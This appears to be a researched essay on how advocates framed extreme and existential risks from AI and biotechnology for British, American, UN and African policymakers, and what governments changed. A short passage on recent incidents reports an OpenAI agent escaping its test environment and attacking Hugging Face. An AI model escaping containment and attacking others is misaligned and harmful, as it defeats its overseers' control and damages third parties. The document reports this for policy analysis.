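After Covid-19, researchers could point to a disaster that every official had lived through. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in June 2021, set out how Britain could prepare for "extreme risks". Mercer had been a policy adviser in the international development secretary's office, and Dannreuther had worked in the Cabinet Office. The report used a format that civil servants know well, a traffic-light rating of how much attention the government already paid to each subject. It rated AI amber and biosecurity a mixture of amber and red,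 with red meaning almost total neglect.

The report's executive summary opens with Britain's recovery after 1945 and the founding of the National Health Service, and never mentions extinction. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe appears later, in a box of definitions. The Future of Humanity Institute's press release for the report quoted Ord comparing those odds to Russian roulette. Journalists therefore saw the alarming number sooner than a busy official reading the report would have.

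The word "resilience" had a great advantage because the government was already using it. In March 2021 ministers had promised a national resilience strategy, and in July they asked the public for evidence. CSER researchers replied in September. Because they were answering an official consultation, they didn't have to persuade anyone that resilience belonged on the agenda. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) praised the government's plan and asked for its opening vision to name extreme risks explicitly. They also connected global catastrophe with regional inequality, which ministers had promised to reduce.

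But resilience usually means withstanding a shock and recovering from it, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe. Some of the best proposals in *Future Proof*, such as screening DNA orders and keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, are measures for prevention. The comparison with Covid-19 is also imperfect, because the pandemic killed well under 1% of humanity, and an official who took it as the model might prepare for far too small a disaster.

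A House of Lords committee did adopt the phrase "extreme risks". It was set up in October 2020 to study "disruptive national hazards", but it called its December 2021 report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems, because two of the committee's members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had endorsed *Future Proof*, and CSER had used the term in its evidence to the committee. The committee also used the phrase in a much broader sense than the researchers did.

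### Insurance and value for money

*Future Proof* also made a case that a finance ministry could follow. Ord and colleagues called their plan an insurance policy and priced many of its parts. A package that included a chief risk officer and a better national risk assessment would cost £8.3 million a year. A team that played the adversary to test the government's plans would cost £800,000. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's joint committee on national security, wrote in her endorsement that many of the changes would be "a rounding error in any Spending Review".

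The insurance comparison helps a minister answer the complaint that Paul Flynn made about swine flu, because few people regret having insured a house that never burned down. But insurance pays out after a fire, and nothing in the plan would pay out after a catastrophe. The proposals are more like smoke alarms, which are worth buying only if they make a deadly fire less likely.

The annual costs in the plan add up to £53.4 million. Ord and colleagues set them against the cost of Covid-19 to Britain in 2020, which they put at more than £300 billion. They don't estimate how far their measures would reduce the risk of another such loss, but anyone can work out how far they would need to:

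£53.4 million ÷ £300 billion ≈ 0.018%

The plan would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another £300 billion disaster by about 1 in 5,600. That is a modest requirement, and it gives officials a specific figure to debate. However, £35 million of the total would buy computing power for socially useful AI projects and safety research, which has little to do with the pandemic losses that make the plan look like good value. Several other proposals, including more research on biosecurity, have no cost estimate.

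On the day *Future Proof* appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk added a more memorable comparison, citing Ord's estimate that the world spends about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, less than people spend on ice cream. The comparison shows only that spending is small, and officials would also need to know whether more money would reduce the risk.

### What sixteen people in policymaking said

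Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, report what some of the intended audience thought. From late 2019 through 2020, the two University of Warwick political scientists interviewed 16 people whose work covered the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted and asked them to suggest others (snowballing).

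The semi-structured interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Everyone got the same open questions, but the interviewer could follow up interesting answers. The questions covered dangers from technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what obstacles governments faced. Nathan and Hyams then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into four themes.

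One theme of the interviews was *scepticism*. Interviewees in different fields thought that existing arrangements were inadequate and that governments would improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior government adviser predicted that the world would treat pandemics as the United States had treated terrorism before September 2001, and would see the need to prepare only when it was too late.

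Nathan and Hyams grouped explanations for this failure under *realism*. The same adviser said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because emergencies look like unpredictable exceptions. A health security specialist at the UN said that in a crisis, governments that make a vaccine will serve their own citizens first, whatever they have agreed. Another interviewee put more blame on lack of time and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

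Interviewees were more hopeful on the theme of *influence*, believing that one person could achieve a great deal by choosing the right words before political positions hardened. The health security specialist described a health ministry asking its treasury for money for "preparedness". Treasury officials want to know what the word means and what return they would get, but the ministry has no standard definition to give them.

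Another interviewee had helped a senior congressional aide make a small wording change in a directive, and the change sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. He said the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. In this case, only the aide had to accept the argument.

Under their last theme, *governance outside government*, Nathan and Hyams report that several interviewees put more hope in professional codes, research funders, investors and better incentives for scientists than in new laws.

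The interviewees disagreed about the label "global catastrophic risk". One said such talk "scares" senior leaders and strikes them as "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead, which is closer to terms risk managers already use. Another hoped that in three to five years they could tell a four-star general they worked on global catastrophic and existential risk without seeming like a "doomsday prepper".

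Both thought that the phrase sounded strange to powerful people in 2020, but one wanted to change it and the other wanted to wait for the audience to change. Their remarks are informed guesses about how generals and ministers think, since neither was a powerful person describing their own reaction. The first had been trying to bring the dangers of advanced AI to decision-makers' attention, and the second had left a government research post for a campaigning or charitable organisation.

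Interviewees agreed more about what to ask for, and those who dealt with current problems tended to prefer specific measures that built on existing practice. When Nathan and Hyams asked a British research official about future technologies, the conversation soon turned to practical lessons from Covid-19. The health security specialist thought that turf battles between agencies would wreck any elegant new system. An AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. Commissioners for future generations, which are popular with academics, did not come up naturally in the interviews.

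This preference makes sense for officials who have seen grand schemes fail, but it favours problems that small measures can solve. A better definition of preparedness won't stop two countries from racing to build the same dangerous technology. Nathan and Hyams similarly think careful language can help with subjects that governments neglect by accident, but that overcoming military rivalry and short electoral cycles requires broader political support. Blunt talk of global catastrophe might help build that support even while it puts off insiders.

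Sixteen interviews can reveal an attitude and the reasoning behind it, but not how common it is. Even a random sample of 16 would miss a view held by one policymaker in ten about 19% of the time, and this sample came through personal contacts, so its members may well share opinions. Some interviewees spoke before Covid-19 and others during it, so their answers partly reflect when they were interviewed. Nathan and Hyams also recorded opinions about language without testing whether different wording changed anyone's decision.

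### Asking lawmakers to sign the word "extinction"

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), later tried the wording that insiders had advised against. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, has published two accounts of the campaign. Both describe her own work, and no independent observer attended the meetings.

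ControlAI asks lawmakers to support a four-sentence statement. The first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies have called for reducing extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. The second praises specialised AI, the third says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and the fourth calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. When ControlAI showed the statement to MPs and staff, they predicted that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it," according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

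García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and that one in three of those she met had signed. By February 2026 she had held 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. These supporters came from several parties and from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures.

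Her method explains part of this success. She shows lawmakers the list of scientists and company heads who have said that AI could cause extinction, and then explains why those people are worried. If she made the claim on her own authority, lawmakers would ask her to prove it. Some lawmakers reply that the companies are exaggerating to attract investment. She answers that independent scientists agree, and that some employees have given up valuable shares to speak out.

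The statement's wording also makes it easier to sign. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so it is true whether or not AI could kill everyone. García Martínez's 2025 account fairly describes the signatories as acknowledging a concern about extinction. But a lawmaker who wanted tighter regulation and thought superintelligence a threat to security could sign even if she privately thought extinction very unlikely.

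Later signatures are also weaker evidence than early ones that the wording persuaded lawmakers. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win. Once she had 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. By then, lawmakers may have been responding to the names on the list as much as to the argument.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. The assessment isn't independent, since both writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they declare. They compare the campaign favourably with eight others, including Zero Hour, which recruited 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill in about five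 and a half years. ControlAI gained supporters roughly twice as fast, with about three people doing the briefings.

Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore the invitation. The 93 supporters at Westminster were roughly one in fifteen members of the two houses. García Martínez also reports no comparison with a milder statement, which might have attracted more people or led to more action. Her figures show that some legislators will support a statement that uses the word "extinction", but not that it is the best word to use.

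The campaign also mostly reached people who could not make policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 meetings with AI companies or their allies and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. A backbencher risks little by signing a statement, but a minister who signed one would have to explain what the government was going to do.

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "what can I do about it?" Since then, she has suggested practical steps earlier in the conversation. She and the officials in Nathan and Hyams's study disagree about how alarming the language should be, but they agree that lawmakers need to be asked for something within their power.

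### National security

In its 2025 impact report, ControlAI says its supporters recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, but that description doesn't mention extinction. The statement they signed contains both claims, so their signatures can support either account.

The security wording became more prominent as the campaign moved towards legislation. On 18 March 2026, with ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, which lgonza describes as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Ministers already use powers of this kind in other emergencies, so the proposal was easier to fit into law than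 a duty to prevent extinction. By early May the Commons had not considered the amendment.

Sobel later introduced a more ambitious bill, also written by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

Describing a risk as a security threat brings in departments with large budgets and people whose job includes planning for unlikely attacks. It also tends to turn attention towards foreign enemies and away from accidents at home. Einstein's letter of 1939 was a national security warning, and it contributed to a race to build the bomb. Officials who hear that superintelligence is a threat to national security may reasonably conclude that their own country should get it first.

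A recent American survey suggests that many security specialists don't want the AI race to take priority over everything else. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including former under secretaries, retired generals and serving officials (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The institute says that 47% had worked for the Defense Department, 36% for the State Department and 17% for Congress, with some having worked for more than one.

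In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked respondents how likely they thought a catastrophe from losing control of AI was, and how much of that risk they would accept. More than half estimated the risk to be at or above their own limit. Respondents also leaned towards caution when weighing speed of development against safety. The researchers call their measure a "Compton Constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge whether the risk of igniting the atmosphere was small enough to go on with the bomb.

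Asking people for their own limit cleverly avoids the need to agree on one acceptable risk, but it hides how much danger each person sees. Someone who would accept a 1% risk counts as part of the majority whether they expect exactly 1% or 50%.

The sample is also a reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and was a partner in it. In their foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Philip Reiner, the think tank's chief executive, write that the sample's size was meant to avoid too much bias in either direction. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for bias in how respondents were chosen. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

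Shanahan and Reiner conclude that practitioners had largely reached the right judgement but their institutions still hadn't acted on it. If so, poor wording may not be the reason for the inaction. Nathan and Hyams had noticed the same thing in climate policy, where many senior officials accept the science but still don't act decisively.

### Incidents that have already happened

The survey closed just before news broke that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campaigners no longer had to ask officials to imagine such an attack. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September, American lawmakers from both parties were putting forward proposals amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their most capable models. The incidents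 were probably not the only reason, since elections were two months away, and most proposals in Congress never become law. García Martínez saw a similar effect in Britain, where sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt whether existing law was adequate.

A past incident has a victim and a date, and nobody needs to estimate its probability. Citing incidents therefore suits governments, which Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said mostly react to events. However, officials may fix the fault that caused the last incident and neglect a worse one that works differently. *Future Proof* warned about this habit, since Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic before 2020 and then faced a coronavirus. Some catastrophes may also happen without a smaller incident first, so a campaign that relies on incidents would have no example to cite beforehand.

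Evidence that incidents persuade the public is easier to find, but it concerns voters, who don't have to draft or fund a law. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held "dial tests", in which people register their reactions to a message while they hear it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with men and women of both political leanings. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophe. Nathan and Hyams also cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which suggests that most people don't regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. If so, the main philosophical reason for stressing extinction may do little to persuade voters.

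Voters' opinions can still reach officials indirectly. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run, 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. García Martínez brings this poll to her meetings, and she finds that some policymakers care about such numbers much more than others.

### Governments outside Europe and North America

Nearly all this evidence comes from Britain, the United States and international bodies. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (July 2026), Iluobe and Selvan study how African governments talk about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They read every document and rated how strongly it emphasised development and safety.

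All 13 national strategies scored high on development. Nigeria connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Safety scores varied much more, with six strategies scoring low and only Nigeria's and Morocco's scoring high. When governments discussed risks, they focused on disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They paid little attention to the concentration of power or to the dangers of increasingly capable systems.

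Iluobe and Selvan suggest that officials find nearer risks easier to handle because they have identifiable victims and fit the work of existing regulators. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees preferred manageable problems for much the same reason. Iluobe and Selvan think the idea that safety is a luxury poorer countries put off is only part of the answer, since disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already doing harm there. They also point to the influence of large technology companies on governments' priorities.

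The audience seems to matter in Africa too. Ethiopia's written strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. A strategy is written for specialists and foreign partners as well as citizens, while a speech has to inspire people.

The ratings depend on the judgement of two authors who want African governments to take AI safety more seriously. They left out some documents because of language and translation problems, and the countries they chose are among the most active on AI. Public statements show what a government wants to emphasise, which may differ from what its officials worry about in private. The study can't show whether a government heard the warnings about catastrophe and set them aside, or whether nobody had briefed it.

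## What have governments changed in their general risk planning?

British officials had begun to study unlikely disasters before they received the 2014 brief. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed most of Europe's airspace for about a week, and Britain's national risk assessment did not include volcanic ash. Ord (2021) notes in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* that officials added it only in 2012, after a second eruption, although records from the 1700s had suggested that such an event was very likely.

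Sir John Beddington, then the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, led a short expert study, known as a Blackett review, of how government handled rare and very damaging events. The Government Office for Science published it in early 2012. Beddington's panel advised departments to use more outside experts, to collect their judgements in a structured way where records were missing, and to look out for near misses. Later that year Jon Day reviewed horizon scanning across Whitehall. He found the work poorly coordinated and recommended that the most senior civil servants oversee it.

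The government had therefore already agreed to do some of what the brief requested. The new request was that officials use these methods on technologies that could threaten the whole world.

### What Britain had planned for

The 2017 National Risk Register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious diseases". Officials planned for up to 750,000 British deaths from influenza, but they expected an emerging disease to make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 was an emerging disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

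Officials had ranked a pandemic among the gravest national risks for a decade, so critics are unfair when they quote the figure of 100, as they often do, as proof that the government ignored pandemics. But officials wrongly assumed that only influenza could cause a very large one, and this affected the plans as well as the numbers. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, research affiliates at CSER, point out in an annex to Ord's paper that the influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown.

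Officials had also failed to finish work they had started. In 2016 they rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. This led to a recommendation for a document setting out who would decide what in a real pandemic, but the House of Lords committee concluded that the government had not properly acted on the recommendation before Covid-19. In 2018 ministers published a Biological Security Strategy, which covered deliberate attacks as well as natural outbreaks. The officials in charge of it were supposed to report to a ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards, but the government disbanded the subcommittee in July 2019, about six months before the pandemic.

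### The Lords inquiry

The twelve members of the Lords committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions. In June 2021 the government let them read a restricted version of the NSRA, and they concluded that much of it did not need to be secret. Secrecy also made the assessment harder to check. Ian Lisk, who chaired a group of public bodies that checked parts of it, said that some of those bodies lacked the security clearance to review all of it.

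The committee's main technical complaint was that the assessment, as of 2021, gave the chance of each event over only the next two years. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of it, argued that a shorter period allowed a more detailed account, because uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks. But Sir Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

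Some arithmetic helps to show when each of them is right. A hazard with a steady 1% chance each year has a 2% chance of occurring within two years, about 5% within five and 14% within fifteen. A longer period raises the score of every steady hazard, so it does little to change their order. The order changes when a danger is growing. Suppose a technology will pose no threat for five years and a 2% yearly threat after that. Over two years or five its score is zero, but over fifteen years it is:

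1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18%

Hargreaves's objection still applies, because nobody can know that the threat will begin in year six. But an assessment that stops at year two also relies on a forecast that no threat will begin later.

The House of Lords committee also doubted the grid on which officials plot likelihood against impact. For malicious attacks and other events without good statistics, the estimated likelihood could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, yet the grid still showed the event as a point. Beddington criticised the impact scores, which officials calculated by averaging the scores for different kinds of harm. He thought the average had little meaning. With seven kinds of harm, an event that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would average 1.6, which looks minor.

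Piers Millett, of the Future of Humanity Institute, added that people get caught up in the likelihood and forget that some rare events are too damaging to set aside. The committee agreed and proposed several changes to the assessment:

- a five-year period, with yearly updates
- a separate fifteen-year assessment for unlikely, slow-moving and very serious risks
- several scenarios for risks that could unfold in different ways
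- a second grid that plots impact against vulnerability, meaning how badly the country would cope

The last idea is useful for an unprecedented technology, because officials can inspect their own hospitals and power stations even when they can't estimate the chance of an attack. But it doesn't help them choose between two dangers for which the country is equally unprepared.

The committee also wanted officials to group risks using a system devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland already used in some form. Renn sorts risks partly by what is unknown about them. Risks in his "Cyclops" class, such as earthquakes, have a large impact and a very uncertain likelihood. Risks in his "Pythia" class are highly uncertain in both impact and likelihood. Most of the technologies in the 2014 brief would belong in the Pythia class, and a planner who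 used the system would at least not have to invent a precise score for them.

On the whole, though, the committee preferred the approach McCafferty had described to MPs in 2014, which was to plan for consequences that many disasters share. To make some allowance for its limits, the committee also asked for a short list of extremely damaging risks that need their own plans.

### Who should check the government's work?

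The committee proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer, to put steady pressure on ministers. The office would set standards, audit departments and report on how ready the country was.

Some witnesses preferred a minister for resilience. Sir Oliver Letwin, who had overseen resilience as a Cabinet minister, thought this would fail because the new minister would lack the rank to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister spend money on something that wasn't currently happening. He wanted a body with legal powers that could embarrass the government every year. An independent office would still depend on the Treasury for its budget, but it could complain publicly.

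The committee also asked for a spending target for resilience. It cited research estimating that the benefits of reducing disaster risk average about four times the cost. That estimate supports spending on flood defences and stronger buildings, but it offers little guidance on technologies that have never caused a disaster, because researchers have no avoided losses to count.

### Three lines of defence

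Toby Ord had sent the committee a more detailed plan. He took its structure from business, where some firms separate the people who manage a risk from those who supervise them and from those who audit both.

His first line would be eight small units inside government departments, covering AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, the electricity grid, research, risk management and international work. The second would be a senior official who has an Office for Risk Management and could hold departments to account. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, which would audit the system and advise the senior official.

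In his evidence to the committee, Ord proposed a new Deputy National Security Adviser for the senior post. In the working paper, he proposed a Chief Risk Officer instead. The costs were the same in both versions.

| Part of the plan | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight departmental units | 2 to 6 each | £2.08 million |
| Senior official and office | 11 | £1.00 million |
| Independent institute | 13 | £1.02 million |
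| **All running costs, as Ord gives them** | | **£4.12 million** |
| Fund for the first changes | | £4.14 million |
| **Total** | | **£8.26 million** |

The three parts add up to £4.10 million, almost exactly the stated running costs. Most of the money would pay for salaries, pensions and offices. The largest unit, for biological security, would have six people and cost £514,000 a year. One of the six might work on screening DNA orders.

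The total is small partly because it excludes computing power for AI safety work and new research on emerging technologies, which Ord notes would need separate funding. His proposed AI unit would have three officials, led by someone on a salary of £58,800. In 2022 the government admitted that it struggled to recruit digital specialists because private companies paid more. A unit at that level of pay could coordinate other people's work, but it might find it hard to question the claims of a leading AI company.

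Ord also wrote that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about twenty experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. This outside support made the plan easier to start but weakened its claim to independence. The institute was meant to check the government's judgement about extreme risks, yet it might have taken both its money and its staff from a small community that already thought those risks were very large. Ord tried to limit this problem by including former civil servants on the staff.

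The Lords committee's proposal resembled Ord's second and third lines, but it put both jobs in one office. A single office would have been simpler, though an office that sets standards and then audits them is partly checking its own work. Neither proposal became government policy.

### The reply and the plans that followed

In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), UK ministers answered 30 recommendations. They accepted nine, including one that only asked them to consider a training course. They refused two and gave no verdict on a proposal to rename the emergency planning team. They said they agreed with "the principle" of the other eighteen.

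Agreement in principle could mean that work was already under way, as with a pandemic plan, or only that ministers would consider the idea again after two further reviews, as with the Chief Risk Officer. Ministers raised the serious objection that a powerful central officer might make departments feel less responsible for their own risks. The committee would probably answer that departments had also been responsible for their own risks before Covid-19.

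| House of Lords proposal | Reply in March 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a ministerial committee on threats and hazards | Accepted | Ministers had already set one up |
| Chief Risk Officer and independent office | Deferred | A head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office |
| Five-year assessment period | Changed: up to five years where possible, two for malicious threats | Officials used both periods for the 2026 register |
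| Fifteen-year assessment of unlikely and slow-moving risks | Not answered directly | A separate method for slow-moving risks |
| Several scenarios for one risk | Accepted where they would reduce uncertainty or need a different response | The 2026 register has eight linked scenarios |
| Publish the NSRA unless security prevents it | Agreed in principle | A fuller public register in August 2023 |
| Spending target for resilience | Agreed in principle, with no target | No target in the December 2022 plan |
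| Yearly debate in Parliament | Accepted | A yearly ministerial statement, first made in December 2023 |
| New Biological Security Strategy | Accepted, for publication in 2022 | Published in June 2023 |
| Preparedness brochure for every household | Aim accepted, no brochure promised | A government website in May 2024 |
| Legal duty on infrastructure operators to publish continuity plans | Refused | Ministers promised to keep it under review |
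| Pay for volunteers who miss work | Refused | A smaller reserve of civil servants considered instead |

The UK Government rejected the proposed duty on infrastructure operators because departments already worked with them and published plans might help an attacker. The same recommendation encouraged regulators to require operators to report near misses, which the Blackett panel also thought important. The government replied that operators already had ways to report significant incidents. But a near miss may not count as a significant incident, and reporting only accidents would lose much of the early warning that near misses provide.

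According to the reply, a committee of civil servants met every quarter to review likely emergencies, but it looked only six months ahead. The Government Office for Science promised a study of how the longer-term trends of ageing, climate change and digital technology might alter existing risks or create new ones.

In December 2022 the government published its Resilience Framework, a plan running to 2030 that put prevention ahead of recovery. The government promised a head of resilience, a training academy and a yearly statement to Parliament. A statement is weaker than the debate that ministers had accepted, because a minister chooses what to report and members get only a short time to ask questions. The head of resilience would also work for the government whose preparations needed checking.

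The official Covid-19 inquiry found the same gap. In its first report, in July 2024, its chair, Baroness Hallett, called for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it. She also criticised planners for relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. She had far more evidence than the Lords of the damage from poor planning, so her agreement strengthens their case.

UK ministers published a Resilience Action Plan and a separate analysis of chronic risks in July 2025. In the plan, they promised to measure the country's resilience better. Officials held a large pandemic exercise called Pegasus that autumn.

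By 2026, Britain had changed how it described and published risks more than it had changed who could challenge the government about them. It had also kept the two-year limit for malicious threats. That limit is reasonable for a terrorist group whose plans may change next month, but poor for engineered pathogens, because the tools for making them may improve steadily for a decade before anybody uses them.

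### A law in the United States

Congress went further than Britain in one respect by writing the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" into law. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

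It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risks within a year and report estimates covering the next thirty years. They then had to add a strategy for feeding, sheltering and protecting civilians to federal emergency plans, test it in an exercise, and send Congress recommendations for changes.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the American government, carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. RAND examined asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. It concluded that the overall danger had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity.

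The assessment compared risks that different agencies usually handle separately, much as the 2014 paper had proposed, but it did not require anyone to reduce them. No published civilian strategy or exercise under the Act is known, although agencies may keep parts of such plans private. The Act focuses on helping people after a catastrophe begins, so even full compliance would do little to prevent an engineered pandemic or a failure of advanced AI.

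### Finland and the United Nations

In 2017 the Global Priorities Project published *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a report led by Sebastian Farquhar and sponsored by the Finnish foreign ministry. The report recommended that the international community set rules for geoengineering research, make plans and hold exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and increase diplomatic support for reducing existential risk. The sponsorship did not commit Finland to any of these recommendations.

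The language later appeared in United Nations reports. Ord wrote a short essay on existential risk for the *Human Development Report* in 2020. A year later, in *Our Common Agenda*, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a regular report on global risks, a special envoy for future generations, and an "emergency platform" to bring governments and international bodies together during a major global shock.

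Member states adopted a weaker version in September 2024. In the Pact for the Future, they asked Guterres to develop procedures for responding to global shocks, but insisted on respect for national sovereignty. They also adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which has no legal force, but only noted his proposal for an envoy. The UN published its first global risk report in 2025, based on a survey of more than a thousand people from governments, business and other fields.

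A survey can show which dangers worry people in many countries, and it may include views that researchers in Oxford and Washington miss, but it can't measure the dangers themselves. The emergency platform would operate only after a shock had started, whereas the 2014 paper asked governments to act beforehand.

### What became of the 2014 proposals?

| Proposal in the 2014 brief | How far governments had taken it by late 2026 |
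|---|---|
| Include technological risks in risk registers | Largely done in Britain, though long-term and unlikely dangers still fit badly |
| A review like Stern's on climate economics | No close equivalent known. RAND's assessment covers the risks but is not an economic review |
| Screening of DNA orders | Partly done. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and American rules relied on research funding |
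| Compulsory insurance for dangerous research | No general scheme known |
| Anonymous reporting of safety concerns | Partly done for AI. The European Commission opened a channel in November 2025 |
| Forecasting programmes | Partly done. British officials have used an internal forecasting platform since 2020 |
| Broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs | Funded but unfinished |

DNA screening has advanced furthest of the proposals that would restrict what people can do. When a customer orders DNA, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, staff check who the customer is and why they want it. Screening can fail if a customer splits a dangerous sequence into short pieces and orders them from different companies, or buys a machine to make the DNA themselves.

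New software can also create sequences that differ from the original but may work the same way. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that existing screening tools missed many toxin variants designed with AI. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The researchers did not make the toxins, so they could not confirm how many would have been dangerous.

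Screening of DNA orders predates the brief. A group of DNA companies agreed on common checks in 2009, and the American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days and make them easier to enforce, but the officials missed the deadline. A condition on research grants doesn't cover customers who use their own money, who may be the ones most worth checking.

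In Britain, Ord and his colleagues called for compulsory screening in 2021, and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy addressed the subject. The government's October 2024 guidance asked companies to screen but did not require it. A company that skips screening can therefore offer faster and cheaper service than one that pays for it, a problem the 2014 paper had described in general terms.

Vaccines attracted much more money, largely because of real epidemics. Governments and charities launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in January 2017, after Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The messenger RNA vaccines used against Covid-19 showed that companies could quickly adapt one method to a new virus. American policy then became less consistent.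 In May 2025 the health department announced $500 million for a universal vaccine project based on older technology, and three months later it cancelled messenger RNA work worth about the same amount.

Governments have made the least progress on insurance, partly because of the Treasury's own principles. After Covid-19, insurers suggested sharing very large risks with the state. The Treasury replied that it should be properly paid for any guarantee and that no scheme should depend on an unlimited one. These conditions are sensible protections for taxpayers, but they rule out full cover for a global catastrophe because nobody can put a limit on its cost in advance.

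### Did the research groups cause any of this?

Research groups have an interest in claiming influence, because donors want evidence that their money has made a difference. CSER has made such claims about the parliamentary group and the Future Generations Bill, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has made them about British resilience and biosecurity policy. These claims can be honest but exaggerated, because a group may not know who else had already persuaded the ministers it met.

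The Lords inquiry provides the best evidence of researchers' access to policymakers. A quarter of the committee had ties to CSER in Cambridge. Lord Rees is one of its founders, and the House of Lords register of interests lists Lords Browne and Triesman as visiting researchers there. They declared those ties. Three of the 85 people who gave oral evidence represented CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute, and both groups also submitted written evidence.

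Access makes influence likely, but it doesn't show which recommendations would have been different without it. The idea of a Chief Risk Officer is a good test, because Ord proposed one in the same year. In the passage leading to its own proposal, the committee cites Letwin, the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, and representatives of the nuclear industry and of a preparedness commission, but not Ord. The title was already common in large companies, so Ord and the committee could both have borrowed it from business.

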